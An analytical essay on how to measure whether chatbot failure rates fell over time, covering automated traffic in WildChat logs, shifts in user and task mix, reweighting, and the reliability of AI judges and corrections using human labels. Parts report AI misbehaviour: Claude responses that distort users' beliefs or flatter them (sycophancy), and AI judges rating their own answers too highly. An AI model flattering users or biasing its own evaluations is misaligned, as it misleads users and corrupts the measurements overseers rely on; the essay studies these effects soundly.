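Replaying old requests shows how a new model handles them, but only fresh logs can show whether failures became rarer as both the models and their users changed. The best public data for this is the WildChat-4.8M sample that Potts and Sudhof labelled for *A paradox of AI fluency*. It has about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025.

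### Did failures become less common in WildChat?

The paper charts users' skill by month but not the failure rate. It links to a repository with the study's code and data. If the files include each transcript's date and failure label, readers could calculate the 27 monthly failure rates in minutes.

The published totals suggest that the failure rate fell. The first study by Potts and Sudhof found failures in 63% of conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. The main analysis, which used the same labelling procedure, found failures in 6,917 of 20,969 transcripts (33%), excluding two unusual blocks of traffic.

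Part of this gap comes from the viral Midjourney prompt, which the first study included and the main analysis leaves out. If copies of it made up a quarter of the older sample and all of them failed, the other conversations failed about 50% of the time. The newer sample has roughly 9,000 other conversations from before May 2024. If half of these failed too, they account for about 4,500 of the 6,917 failures. That leaves about 2,400 failures among the 12,000 later conversations, or 20%.

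A fall from 50% to 20% would be large, but this estimate is rough. It is based on the assumption that the Midjourney prompt was equally common every month until it disappeared, and it doesn't show why the rate fell.

The sampling method also changes in November 2023. Transcripts up to October 2023 come from the first study's filtered sample, which has no immediate refusals or adversarial prompts. For transcripts from November onward, Potts and Sudhof sampled at random from the open version of WildChat-4.8M. WildChat's GPT-4 chatbot also returned at about that time, after a four-month gap. A jump in the failure rate in November 2023 could therefore come from the new selection rule or the return of GPT-4, even if neither model had changed.

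### Midjourney and Blockman Go

The two blocks that Potts and Sudhof removed are large enough to create trends on their own. The first is the 4,335 Midjourney transcripts from before October 2024. The second is 1,654 transcripts from April to July 2025 whose prompts give the chatbot the role of an AI named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Someone was probably using WildChat's free service to run a chat agent. These transcripts make up about 41% of the sample for those four months.

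Both blocks distort the study's charts of user skill. The AI judge rated the user as moderately skilled in 98% of the Midjourney transcripts, so the share of moderately skilled users falls over time in the full sample but not when those transcripts are removed. The rating is also doubtful, because a long prompt pasted from the internet reflects the skill of the person who wrote it rather than the user who pasted it.

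The judge put 64% of the Blockman transcripts in the lowest skill group, which creates a sharp rise in that group in spring 2025. Without them, the rise is smaller and noisier. It is also unclear whose skill the judge was rating, since successive messages in a single Blockman conversation seem to come from different players.

The same thing can happen to a failure rate. Suppose the Midjourney conversations fail 90% of the time, the Blockman conversations 10% and all others 30%, and that these rates never change. The rates are invented, but the shares are close to those in the sample.

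| Period | Midjourney | Blockman | Other | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to September 2024 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 45% |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| April to July 2025 | 0% | 41% | 59% | 22% |

The overall failure rate falls by half even though the chatbot hasn't improved. If the Blockman conversations failed more often than the others, which is possible in a chat where several people talk at once, the rate would rise in the last step instead.

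Potts and Sudhof see no single right answer about whether to include these blocks, since real services do attract such traffic. A company measuring how often its service fails should count them, but someone measuring whether the models improved should not let one popular prompt or program determine the result.

### Templated conversations

Midjourney and Blockman are only the two largest cases. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) searched the open version of WildChat-4.8M for templated conversations, defined as those whose first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations. They found 774 templates, which account for about 1.25 million conversations, or 39% of the dataset.

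The ten most common templates alone account for more than 15%. They include instructions to write Russian film descriptions, check whether a text is a job advertisement, and translate recipes from English into French. All ten except the Midjourney prompt surged after September 2024. An unfiltered comparison of 2023 with 2025 therefore partly compares messages written by people with messages sent by programs.

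Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 in their main analysis. They preferred a cutoff date because removing the templated conversations cut the later spikes in traffic by more than half but still left traffic abnormally high. The cutoff suits a study of how people behave, but a study of whether models improved would lose every conversation with GPT-4.1-mini and most of GPT-4o's time in the dataset.

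The alternative is deduplication, which keeps only one copy of each repeated conversation. This works well for exact copies but less well for templates, because the same instructions can come with a different recipe each time, and a model may translate one correctly and get the next one wrong. A better approach is to label a sample from each template, calculate its failure rate and give the whole template the weight of one conversation. The Blockman agent would then count once instead of 1,654 times.

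No simple rule catches every repeated prompt. Matching on the first 500 characters, for example, misses slightly reworded prompts and repeated messages shorter than 500 characters. Removing templates also leaves less data. In the Blockman months, an average of about 590 of each month's 1,000 transcripts remain, so the sampling error on a 30% failure rate grows from about ±2.8 to ±3.7 percentage points.

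### Counting by user

Researchers can also limit the influence of heavy users by calculating a failure rate for each user and averaging those rates. If user u has n_u conversations, of which f_u fail, and there are U users, then

F_user = (1 ÷ U) × Σ (f_u ÷ n_u)

Suppose one program sends 10,000 conversations and 5% of them fail, while 10,000 people each have one conversation and 40% of those fail. The failure rate per conversation is 22.5%, but the average failure rate per user is about 40%. If the program stops, the rate per conversation rises to 40% and the rate per user barely changes.

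In WildChat, a "user" is a hashed internet address. Hicke and Tomlinson found that after September 2024, the number of addresses surged along with the number of conversations, while the share of conversations from returning addresses dropped. Some automated traffic seems to come from many addresses, so a count by user would include one program many times. Researchers therefore need to deal with templates before counting by user.

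### Skilled users see more failures

Even without automated traffic, the failure rate in a log depends on who is chatting. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each user's fluency, or skill with AI, as minimal, low, moderate or high. In the sample without the two blocks, 24% of transcripts from the least fluent users contain a failure, compared with 64% from the most fluent.

Fluent users attempt harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent group. In a statistical model, each step up in complexity lowers the odds of success by about 40%, and each additional turn lowers them by about 21%. With complexity and number of turns held constant, each step up in fluency raises the odds by about 12%, so fluent users do not seem to be worse at getting good answers.

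If ten percentage points of traffic move from the most fluent group to the least fluent, the overall failure rate falls by four points (10% × 40 points), even if no model changes. Highly fluent users are rare in WildChat, so this exact shift is unrealistic, but shifts between larger groups can also change the overall rate. The least fluent group did grow over the 27 months, even without the Blockman transcripts, so some of the apparent fall in WildChat's failure rate may come from easier requests.

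People learning to use chatbots may explain only part of such trends. Hicke and Tomlinson tested this on about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed very little. The complexity of a person's messages grew by 6–10%, and the share of tasks completed grew by at most 2%. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

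The user population changed mainly because new users had different habits. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later already behaved differently from those who started earlier.

### Separating the mix from the rates

If researchers can sort conversations into groups, by task or by type of user, they can calculate how much of a change comes from the mix. Let w_j be group j's share of all conversations and r_j its failure rate. The overall rate is

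F = Σ w_j r_j

Between period 1 and period 2, the change in F is the sum of two parts:

mix part = Σ (w_j2 − w_j1) × (r_j1 + r_j2) ÷ 2

rate part = Σ (r_j2 − r_j1) × (w_j1 + w_j2) ÷ 2

To get the mix part, multiply each group's change in size by its average failure rate over the two periods, then sum across groups. The rate part is the same sum with each group's change in failure rate multiplied by its average size. The two parts add up exactly to the change in F.

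Here is an invented example in which the chatbot gets better for everyone:

| | Share, period 1 | Failure rate, period 1 | Share, period 2 | Failure rate, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fluent users | 80% | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| More fluent users | 20% | 64% | 50% | 56% |
| All users | 100% | 32% | 100% | 38% |

Both groups have fewer failures in period 2, but the overall failure rate rises by six points, an example of Simpson's paradox. The change in mix adds (−0.3 × 22) + (0.3 × 60) = +11.4 points, and the change in the groups' failure rates adds (−4 × 0.65) + (−8 × 0.35) = −5.4 points.

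The same calculation helps interpret a real trend in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the chatbot completed each user's main task, and the completion rate rose slightly before September 2024. This is close to a published trend in success, but the mix of tasks changed at the same time. Text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations, while simple factual lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6% and information gathering also halved.

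The judge considered text generation complete more often than any other task. Among WildChat's less active users, the completion rate was 94.4% for text generation, 85.8% for lookups and 86.1% for information gathering. If these rates had stayed constant, the shift in tasks alone would have raised overall completion by about three points. The total rise was small, so better models may explain little of it.

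The completion label is also weak evidence. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both checked, and the AI judge often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had only said hello. Part of a rise in completion could therefore come from fewer people testing the chatbot with a greeting.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

To show a trend without changes in the mix, researchers can calculate what the failure rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same. They choose a fixed set of shares w*_j and apply it to every period:

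F*_t = Σ w*_j r_jt

In the example above, using the shares from period 1 gives a failure rate of (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 56%) = 27.2% in period 2. The rate then falls by 4.8 points, from 32% to 27.2%, instead of rising to 38%. Using the shares from period 2, it falls by 6 points, from 44% to 38%. If one group had improved and the other had become worse, the choice of shares could even determine whether the overall rate rose or fell, so researchers should report results for more than one set of shares.

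Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In period 2, each conversation with a less fluent user counts 1.6 times and each one with a more fluent user 0.4 times. A sample of 1,000 weighted this way is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 735. The loss is much greater when one group comes to make up most of the log. One topic category grew from 34% of Australian WildChat conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Restoring the 2023 mix would mean relying heavily on the few conversations left in the other categories. A task that did not exist in the earlier period has no earlier failure rate to compare with.

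The choice of groups matters even more than the choice of weights. It is safer to group conversations by things the chatbot's response cannot affect, such as the topic, language and length of the user's first message, than by the user's fluency. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) divides WildChat by user group and location, and both could serve this purpose. Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency after reading the whole conversation, and questioning or refining the chatbot's answers counts as a sign of skill. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes gives people less to question, so as models improve, the judge could rate the same people as less fluent. Holding the fluency mix constant would then hide part of the improvement.

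Reweighting also assumes that tasks within a group stay equally difficult. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that this assumption fails even for well-defined test questions. When tested on questions from different years, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were both worse at predicting scientific citations for more recent papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news articles. The models had not changed, so the difference came from the material.

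Researchers could check whether prompts became harder or easier over time by giving prompts from every month to one fixed model and looking for a trend in its failure rate. The model would have to fail fairly often, because a model that answers almost everything correctly would have nearly the same failure rate in easy and hard months. WildChat already allows a partial version of this check, because the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answered almost half of the conversations in the first release. If its failure rate changed substantially from month to month, model improvements could not be the reason.

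### Following the same people

Another way to keep the mix of users constant is to follow a fixed group, such as the 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. However, the same people can still change what they ask. The donors' conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely to be about programming than their conversations with GPT-3.5 and 33% more likely to be about health, while role-play almost tripled.

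This seems to conflict with the finding that Copilot users hardly changed. The donors' histories are much longer, averaging almost two years, so slow changes have more time to add up. The comparison by model also pools everyone's conversations, so donors who started later affect the GPT-4o figures more than the GPT-3.5 ones. Researchers would need to compare each donor's early and late conversations to separate changes within individuals from changes in the mix of donors. The diversity of topics per donor rose steadily, especially after GPT-4o arrived, so at least some of the change probably happened within individuals.

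A fixed group of users therefore still needs reweighting by task. It is also more likely to leave out the people the chatbot served worst, because anyone who gave up early would not have reached the 100 conversations the study required.

### A problem that became more common

Companies have far more data than outside researchers, but they face the same difficulty in explaining a trend. One example is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The term means signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. For instance, Claude might agree without question that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side.

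Anthropic reported that in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common type of severe case, distortion of the user's beliefs, occurred about once in every 1,300 conversations.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team could not use them to study a longer trend. Instead, they used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over this period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

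A change in topics explains part of the rise. The six topics with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, all became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that rates rose within those topics.

The rise within topics still does not show that Claude became worse. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the new models cannot be the whole explanation. Signs that users were vulnerable, such as a personal crisis or acute distress, also became much more common. People may have become more willing to discuss such problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

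Better models could have caused some of the increase. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer reasons to click thumbs down, and every other kind of conversation becomes a larger share of those with a rating. The published ratings suggest that this effect was small. The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. If the only change was fewer thumbs-down ratings, the share of other conversations would have grown by about a tenth. From May to July 2025, when the sharp increase took place, it would have grown by less than 3%, which would raise a rate of 4% to 4.1%.

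Anthropic says it "can't pinpoint why" disempowerment potential increased. It also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Both can be true if people are asking Claude more of the personal questions on which flattery does the most damage.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs up than average, so a failure rate based on complaints would have counted many of them as successes.

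Anthropic could narrow down the cause of the increase by running its 2025 models on the rated conversations from late 2024. If the newer models gave more disempowering responses to the same messages, changes in the models would explain at least part of the increase. If they gave fewer, the increase would have to come from changes in who was using Claude, what users asked or which conversations they chose to rate.

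## How changes in the AI judge or the definition distort a trend

Changing the AI judge or the definition of failure can change the failure rate, even when the conversations and the models stay the same. The two versions of the paper by Potts and Sudhof show how large this effect can be. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found "goal failure" in 29,640 of 168,563 WildChat transcripts from 2023 and 2024, or 18%. In the second version, which uses the same dataset, the failure rate is 63%. The most common type of failure also changed, from "the drift" to "the walkaway".

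This gap of 45 percentage points is larger than the fall of about 32 points between old and new responses in Future-2K. If a company used the second method on its old logs and the first method on its new ones, it would report a large improvement even if its chatbot had not changed.

Between the versions, Opus 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the definition expanded to include answers that are merely inadequate, and the judge began to work from other models' tags. The samples also differ. Potts and Sudhof do not report results for the same transcripts under both methods, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Labelling even 1,000 transcripts both ways would separate the effect of the method from that of the sample.

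### Rates from other studies

Comparing rates from different research teams is even riskier. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to report on their own ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. The students chose which conversations to submit and described what they wanted and how it went. Two researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed an unmet goal. By this standard, 45 of 194 conversations (23%) failed.

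This definition leaves out any wrong answer that the student believed, so it misses most cases of the confidence trap. But it includes failures that a judge could not find in the transcript. For example, one student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that the chatbot "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", which nothing in the transcript revealed.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports a much higher figure, with "friction" in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations on Claude's website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Friction means anything that slows the user's progress, including a vague request and the messages needed to clarify it. Of the conversations with friction, the model alone caused it in 38.6% (about 19% of all conversations) and the user alone in 19.4%. The rest had more than one source.

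*I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter about the study, uses the heading "Half of all conversations break", which goes too far. A chatbot that asks which of two files the user means has caused friction, but the conversation hasn't broken. If a new model asked such questions more often, the friction rate could rise while the failure rate fell.

People also did little to check the labels in the Stanford study. The team tested its instructions for each attribute on ten WildChat conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially matched the human labels 56% of the time, and the team revised the instructions until the model matched all of them. A perfect score on ten conversations is limited evidence of accuracy, because even on new conversations, a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker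 still here because the team had used the same conversations to revise the instructions. For privacy reasons, the team could not check the labels on the Claude conversations.

| Study | Conversations | What counts | Who decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof, first version | WildChat, 2023–2024 | Goal failure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% |
| Potts and Sudhof, second version | WildChat, 2023–2024 | Wrong, off-target or inadequate answers | Claude Opus 4.6, using three models' tags | 63% |
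| Ojewale and colleagues | Students' ChatGPT conversations | Unmet goal according to the student | Two researchers, using students' notes and ratings | 23% |
| Shao and colleagues | Claude's website, spring 2026 | Anything that slows progress | An AI classifier | 50% |

Comparing these figures doesn't show whether chatbots improved, though someone could use them to argue that failures rose from 18% to 50% or fell from 63% to 23%.

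### How often judges agree

Potts and Sudhof tested their method by having Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 transcripts each and comparing the results. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two judges sometimes agree by luck. If both mark 90% of transcripts as successes at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

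For the failure label, kappa was 0.84 when both judges read the same report of tags and 0.62 when they read the transcript alone. The published figures fit a calculation that treats the four labels (none, visible, invisible and mixed) as separate yes-or-no questions. Each judge answers yes to one question and no to the other three, so chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. With the shared report, the judges agreed on 94% of the answers, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 = 0.84.

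Potts and Sudhof's agreement figures for each label imply that the judges chose different labels for about 12% of transcripts when they used the tags, and about 28% when they read the transcript alone. The paper reports only 6% disagreement, which understates the problem because it counts each of the four questions separately. If one judge chooses "invisible" and the other "none", they still agree on two of the four.

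The failure rate depends only on whether a judge chooses "none". The judges' agreement on that choice, measured by kappa, fell from 0.85 with the tags to 0.42 with the transcript alone. With the transcript alone, they disagreed on 22% of transcripts. If all those disagreements went in the same direction, replacing one judge with the other would change the failure rate by 22 percentage points.

The failure mix can depend on the judge even more. When the judges read only the transcript, they agreed on just 49% of decisions about the walkaway, with a kappa of 0.16. These figures imply that one judge's rate of using the label was at least 40 percentage points higher than the other's. The drift, the most common failure type in the first version, had a kappa of only 0.32 even when the judges shared the tags.

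Some of the tags are unreliable too. Kappa was 0.10 for "over-delivered", 0.20 for "silent assumption" and 0.21 for "generate without clarifying". On the last tag, the models agreed 63% of the time, and chance alone would produce about 53% agreement. The changes in over-delivering and clarifying in Future-2K are therefore uncertain. The rise in malfunctions is more credible because that tag had a kappa of 0.78.

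### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges who use the same tags also share any mistakes in them, so they can agree with each other and still be wrong. Some of the improvement from 0.62 to 0.84 may therefore come from sharing tags rather than from better judgment.

Judges can share mistakes even when they work separately. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

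Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2 votes. People also disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. Labelling failures has the same difficulty, since people can disagree about whether an answer was good enough.

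Measuring a judge's accuracy, rather than its consistency, requires comparing its labels with better evidence. Potts and Sudhof reviewed some transcripts while developing their method, but they chose Opus 4.6 as the judge based on an "informal estimation" and do not report how often its labels match a person's.

In the first version, Opus 4.6 confirmed 93% of a sample of failures and considered another 2% plausible. This was one model checking another, and because the sample included only transcripts already labelled as failures, the check could reveal false alarms but not failures that Sonnet 4.5 had missed.

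### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a success by mistake. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of successes that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The table shows the failure rates it would report for an old model that fails 40% of the time and a new one that fails 5% of the time.

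| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | Successes flagged by mistake | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 3% | 39% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% |

The old model's rate is almost right because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The new model's rate is almost twice what it should be, and about half of its flagged conversations are successes. Even a model that never failed would have an observed failure rate of 5%.

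If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the observed change will have the right direction but will be smaller than the true change. It equals the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. In this example J is 0.85, so a true fall of 35 points looks like a fall of 29.75 points.

Future-2K could have this problem. If its judge had the error rates in this example, an observed rate of just under 10% would correspond to a true rate of just under 6%.

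### When the judge is no better than the model

A judge's errors may change as models improve, because subtle mistakes are harder to spot when the model is about as capable as the judge. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their judges are much more capable than the models in WildChat, which makes failures easier to detect. The judges lose most of that advantage in Future-2K.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 13 models as judges and found that they seemed relatively reliable when answers clearly differed in quality but struggled with subtle differences. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a judge may miss errors made by related models because it shares their knowledge gaps.

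Suppose a judge's specificity stays at 0.95, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 for the old model to 0.50 for the new one.

| True failure rate, old and new | Observed failure rate, old and new |
|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 39% and 23% |
| 40% and 20% | 39% and 14% |

In the top row, the failure rate seems to fall by 41% even though the new model is no better. In the bottom row, the failure rate seems to fall by 64%, but the real drop is 50%.

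This effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop in Future-2K. If the true failure rate had not changed and specificity had stayed at 0.95, the judge would have had to miss about five out of six failures by the newer models. That is especially hard to believe for GPT-4.1, which is almost a year older than GPT-5.4, so the judges probably still had an advantage over it. The effect matters more in comparisons among the newest models.

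The judge's specificity can also fall, which could hide progress. If a new model correctly mentions an event that happened after the judge's training, the judge may label it a fabrication.

In practice, a judge's error rates differ between the models it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. But when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, close to guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen. An AI judge can therefore get even the direction of a difference wrong, though a stronger judge would probably do better.

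A judge can also get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an AI judge and a human mostly preferred the same versions of computer code, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. This is weak evidence because it rests on one person's ratings of 20 pairs, and it is unclear whose ratings were more accurate.

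### Judges that favor their own answers

Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, can also exaggerate progress. If a new model judges its own answers and an old model's, only the new answers get inflated ratings.

In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken this self-preference, and showing the judges which model had written each answer changed it by only about 8%. Hiding the models' names is therefore not enough to prevent it.

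A judge can also approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favors its own wrong answers with how often it favors similar wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counting only the difference as self-preference. A stronger judge may fix errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but self-preference calls for a judge that did not write the answers.

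Choosing another model from the same company may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges favoring models from their own family even when they graded with a rubric. This does not always happen. The other judge in Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B, also placed the older Gemma 3 behind Qwen.

The two-stage method that Potts and Sudhof use gives some protection against a judge favoring its own answers, because the judge receives only the tags and cannot recognize its own writing. The tags themselves can still be biased when Opus 4.6 tags its own answers. Potts and Sudhof could test for this by removing each model's tags for its own answers and checking whether that model's failure rate rises.

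### Relabelling with one judge

The simplest remedy is to label old and new conversations with the same judge, using the same model version, instructions and rules for excluding transcripts. A downloadable model helps because researchers can keep a copy after the company stops offering it.

Even a fixed judge can give different verdicts on the same item. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0. Random changes like this mostly average out in the failure rate of a large sample, but they affect prompt-by-prompt comparisons more. Labelling a sample twice with the same judge shows how often they happen.

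When a better judge becomes available, researchers should use it on both the old and new transcripts. If that costs too much, they can have both judges label the same sample from each period. Comparing the labels shows how much of a change in the measured failure rate comes from the new judge.

Using the same judge throughout solves only part of the problem, because its errors can still depend on which model wrote the answers. To measure those errors, researchers need human labels for a sample of answers from each model or period.

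### Correcting the rate with human labels

People can label a sample of the judge's transcripts to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using these figures in a correction that dates from 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the new model in the earlier example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 5%, the true rate. In practice, sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the margin of error has to include their uncertainty. If o is the observed rate, p the corrected rate and n the number of transcripts the judge labelled, the standard error is approximately

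√[o(1 − o) ÷ n + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m_F + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m_S] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here m_F and m_S are the numbers of real failures and successes in the human-labelled sample. The margin of error for a 95% interval is about twice the standard error. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples.

Suppose the judge labels 2,000 transcripts from the new model, and people check 100 failures and 100 successes. The corrected rate is 5%, but the interval runs from about 0% to 10%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Nearly all of the new model's conversations are successes, so even a small error in that estimate noticeably changes the corrected rate. With 1,000 human-labelled successes instead of 100, the interval shrinks to about 3% to 7%.

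The correction can make a trend less accurate if researchers apply the judge's error rates on one model to another. In the earlier example where sensitivity falls to 0.50, the new model's true failure rate is 20% and its observed rate is 14%. Correcting it with the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives 10.6%, which is further from the true rate. Similarly, in Fiedler's biology test, using one correction for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33 points, although Gemma was actually ahead.

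Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let those rates vary between kinds of answers.

If people have to label conversations anyway, researchers could calculate the failure rate from those labels alone. They could also combine the human labels with the AI judge's labels, using a method called PPI++. This method starts with the failure rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of that sample than of the full log. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less reliable.

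The table shows approximate margins of error, in percentage points, if people label 1,000 random conversations and the judge labels a very large log. It assumes the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Corrected judge | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ±3.0 | ±1.9 | ±1.6 |
| 5% | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | ±1.0 |

At a failure rate of 40%, the corrected judge is much more precise than the human labels alone. At 5%, it is slightly less precise, because the false alarms outnumber the real failures it finds. PPI++ does best in both cases, but the judge saves fewer human labels when failures are rare. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half.

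PPI++ also got the direction right in Fiedler's biology test, but it estimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Even the best correction could not fully make up for a very poor judge.

Human labels also contain errors. A person who reads only the transcript may not know what the user wanted, and Ojewale and colleagues found that most failures were recognizable only with the student's account. Users can explain what they wanted, but they cannot report mistakes they never noticed. The best labels would combine the user's account with a check by someone who knows the subject. This is expensive, and it is impossible for old WildChat conversations because their users are anonymous.

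### Using several judges

Taking a majority vote among several AI judges helps less than it seems. In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In another test, the panel did worse than the best model, scoring 77.7% against 84.2%. Kohli also gave more weight to the more accurate judges, but this recovered little of the accuracy lost because the judges made the same errors.

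Using several judges is more useful if researchers keep the results separate, so that they can compare the trends. Each judge can label both the old and the new responses. If the failure rate falls from 60% to 20% with one judge and from 30% to 10% with another, the rates differ but both fall by two-thirds. If the fall is much larger when the new model judges its own responses, self-preference is a likely cause.

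The judges should come from different companies, and at least one should be unrelated to the models being compared. *Beyond Leaderboards* gives similar advice but acknowledges that its own chatbot test does not follow it. Judges that agree on a trend could still all be missing the same failures by the newer model, so people still need to check some of the conversations that every judge labelled a success.

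## What it means when the total falls and the mix stays similar

The failure rate in Future-2K fell by more than three-quarters, but the mix of failures looked similar. The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap remained the most common archetypes for all four newer models, and most failures were still invisible.

Potts and Sudhof had expected something like this, arguing in the first version of their paper that the types of failure and the gap between visible and invisible ones were "more durable than the specific numbers". They read the Future-2K result as support. If they are right, a company can build its monitoring around the archetypes and keep that monitoring when the model changes. It could also keep using the archetypes to choose remedies, such as a model that expresses doubt more accurately if confidence traps are frequent, or a step in which the chatbot checks that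 it has understood the request if drift is frequent.

### Rates and shares

It is easy to misread a similar mix as a sign that the old problems have persisted. If a type makes up a share p_k of the failures, its rate among all responses is r_k = F × p_k. Between an old and a new model, the rate therefore changes by

r_k,new ÷ r_k,old = (F_new ÷ F_old) × (p_k,new ÷ p_k,old)

When a type's share of all failures stays the same, the last term is 1, and that type's rate falls by the same factor as the total. If the failure rate drops from 40% to 8% and the mix stays constant, every type of failure has become one-fifth as common.

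But a large drop in the total can also hide a lack of progress on one type. Suppose 1% of the old model's failures are dangerous advice, such as a wrong dose of a medicine. Here are two possible new models, with failures counted per 10,000 responses:

| | Old model | New model, same mix | New model, dangerous advice unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Other failures | 3,960 | 792 | 760 |
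| All failures | 4,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Failure rate | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| Dangerous advice as a share of failures | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Both new models fail on 8% of responses, and a list of their three most common failures could be identical, but the model in the last column gives dangerous advice as often as the old one did. Dangerous advice makes up five times as large a share of its failures only because its other failures have become rarer. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that dangerous advice had become five times as common.

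Readers need the rate to estimate how likely a chatbot is to give dangerous advice, and the shares to predict what 100 failed conversations will contain.

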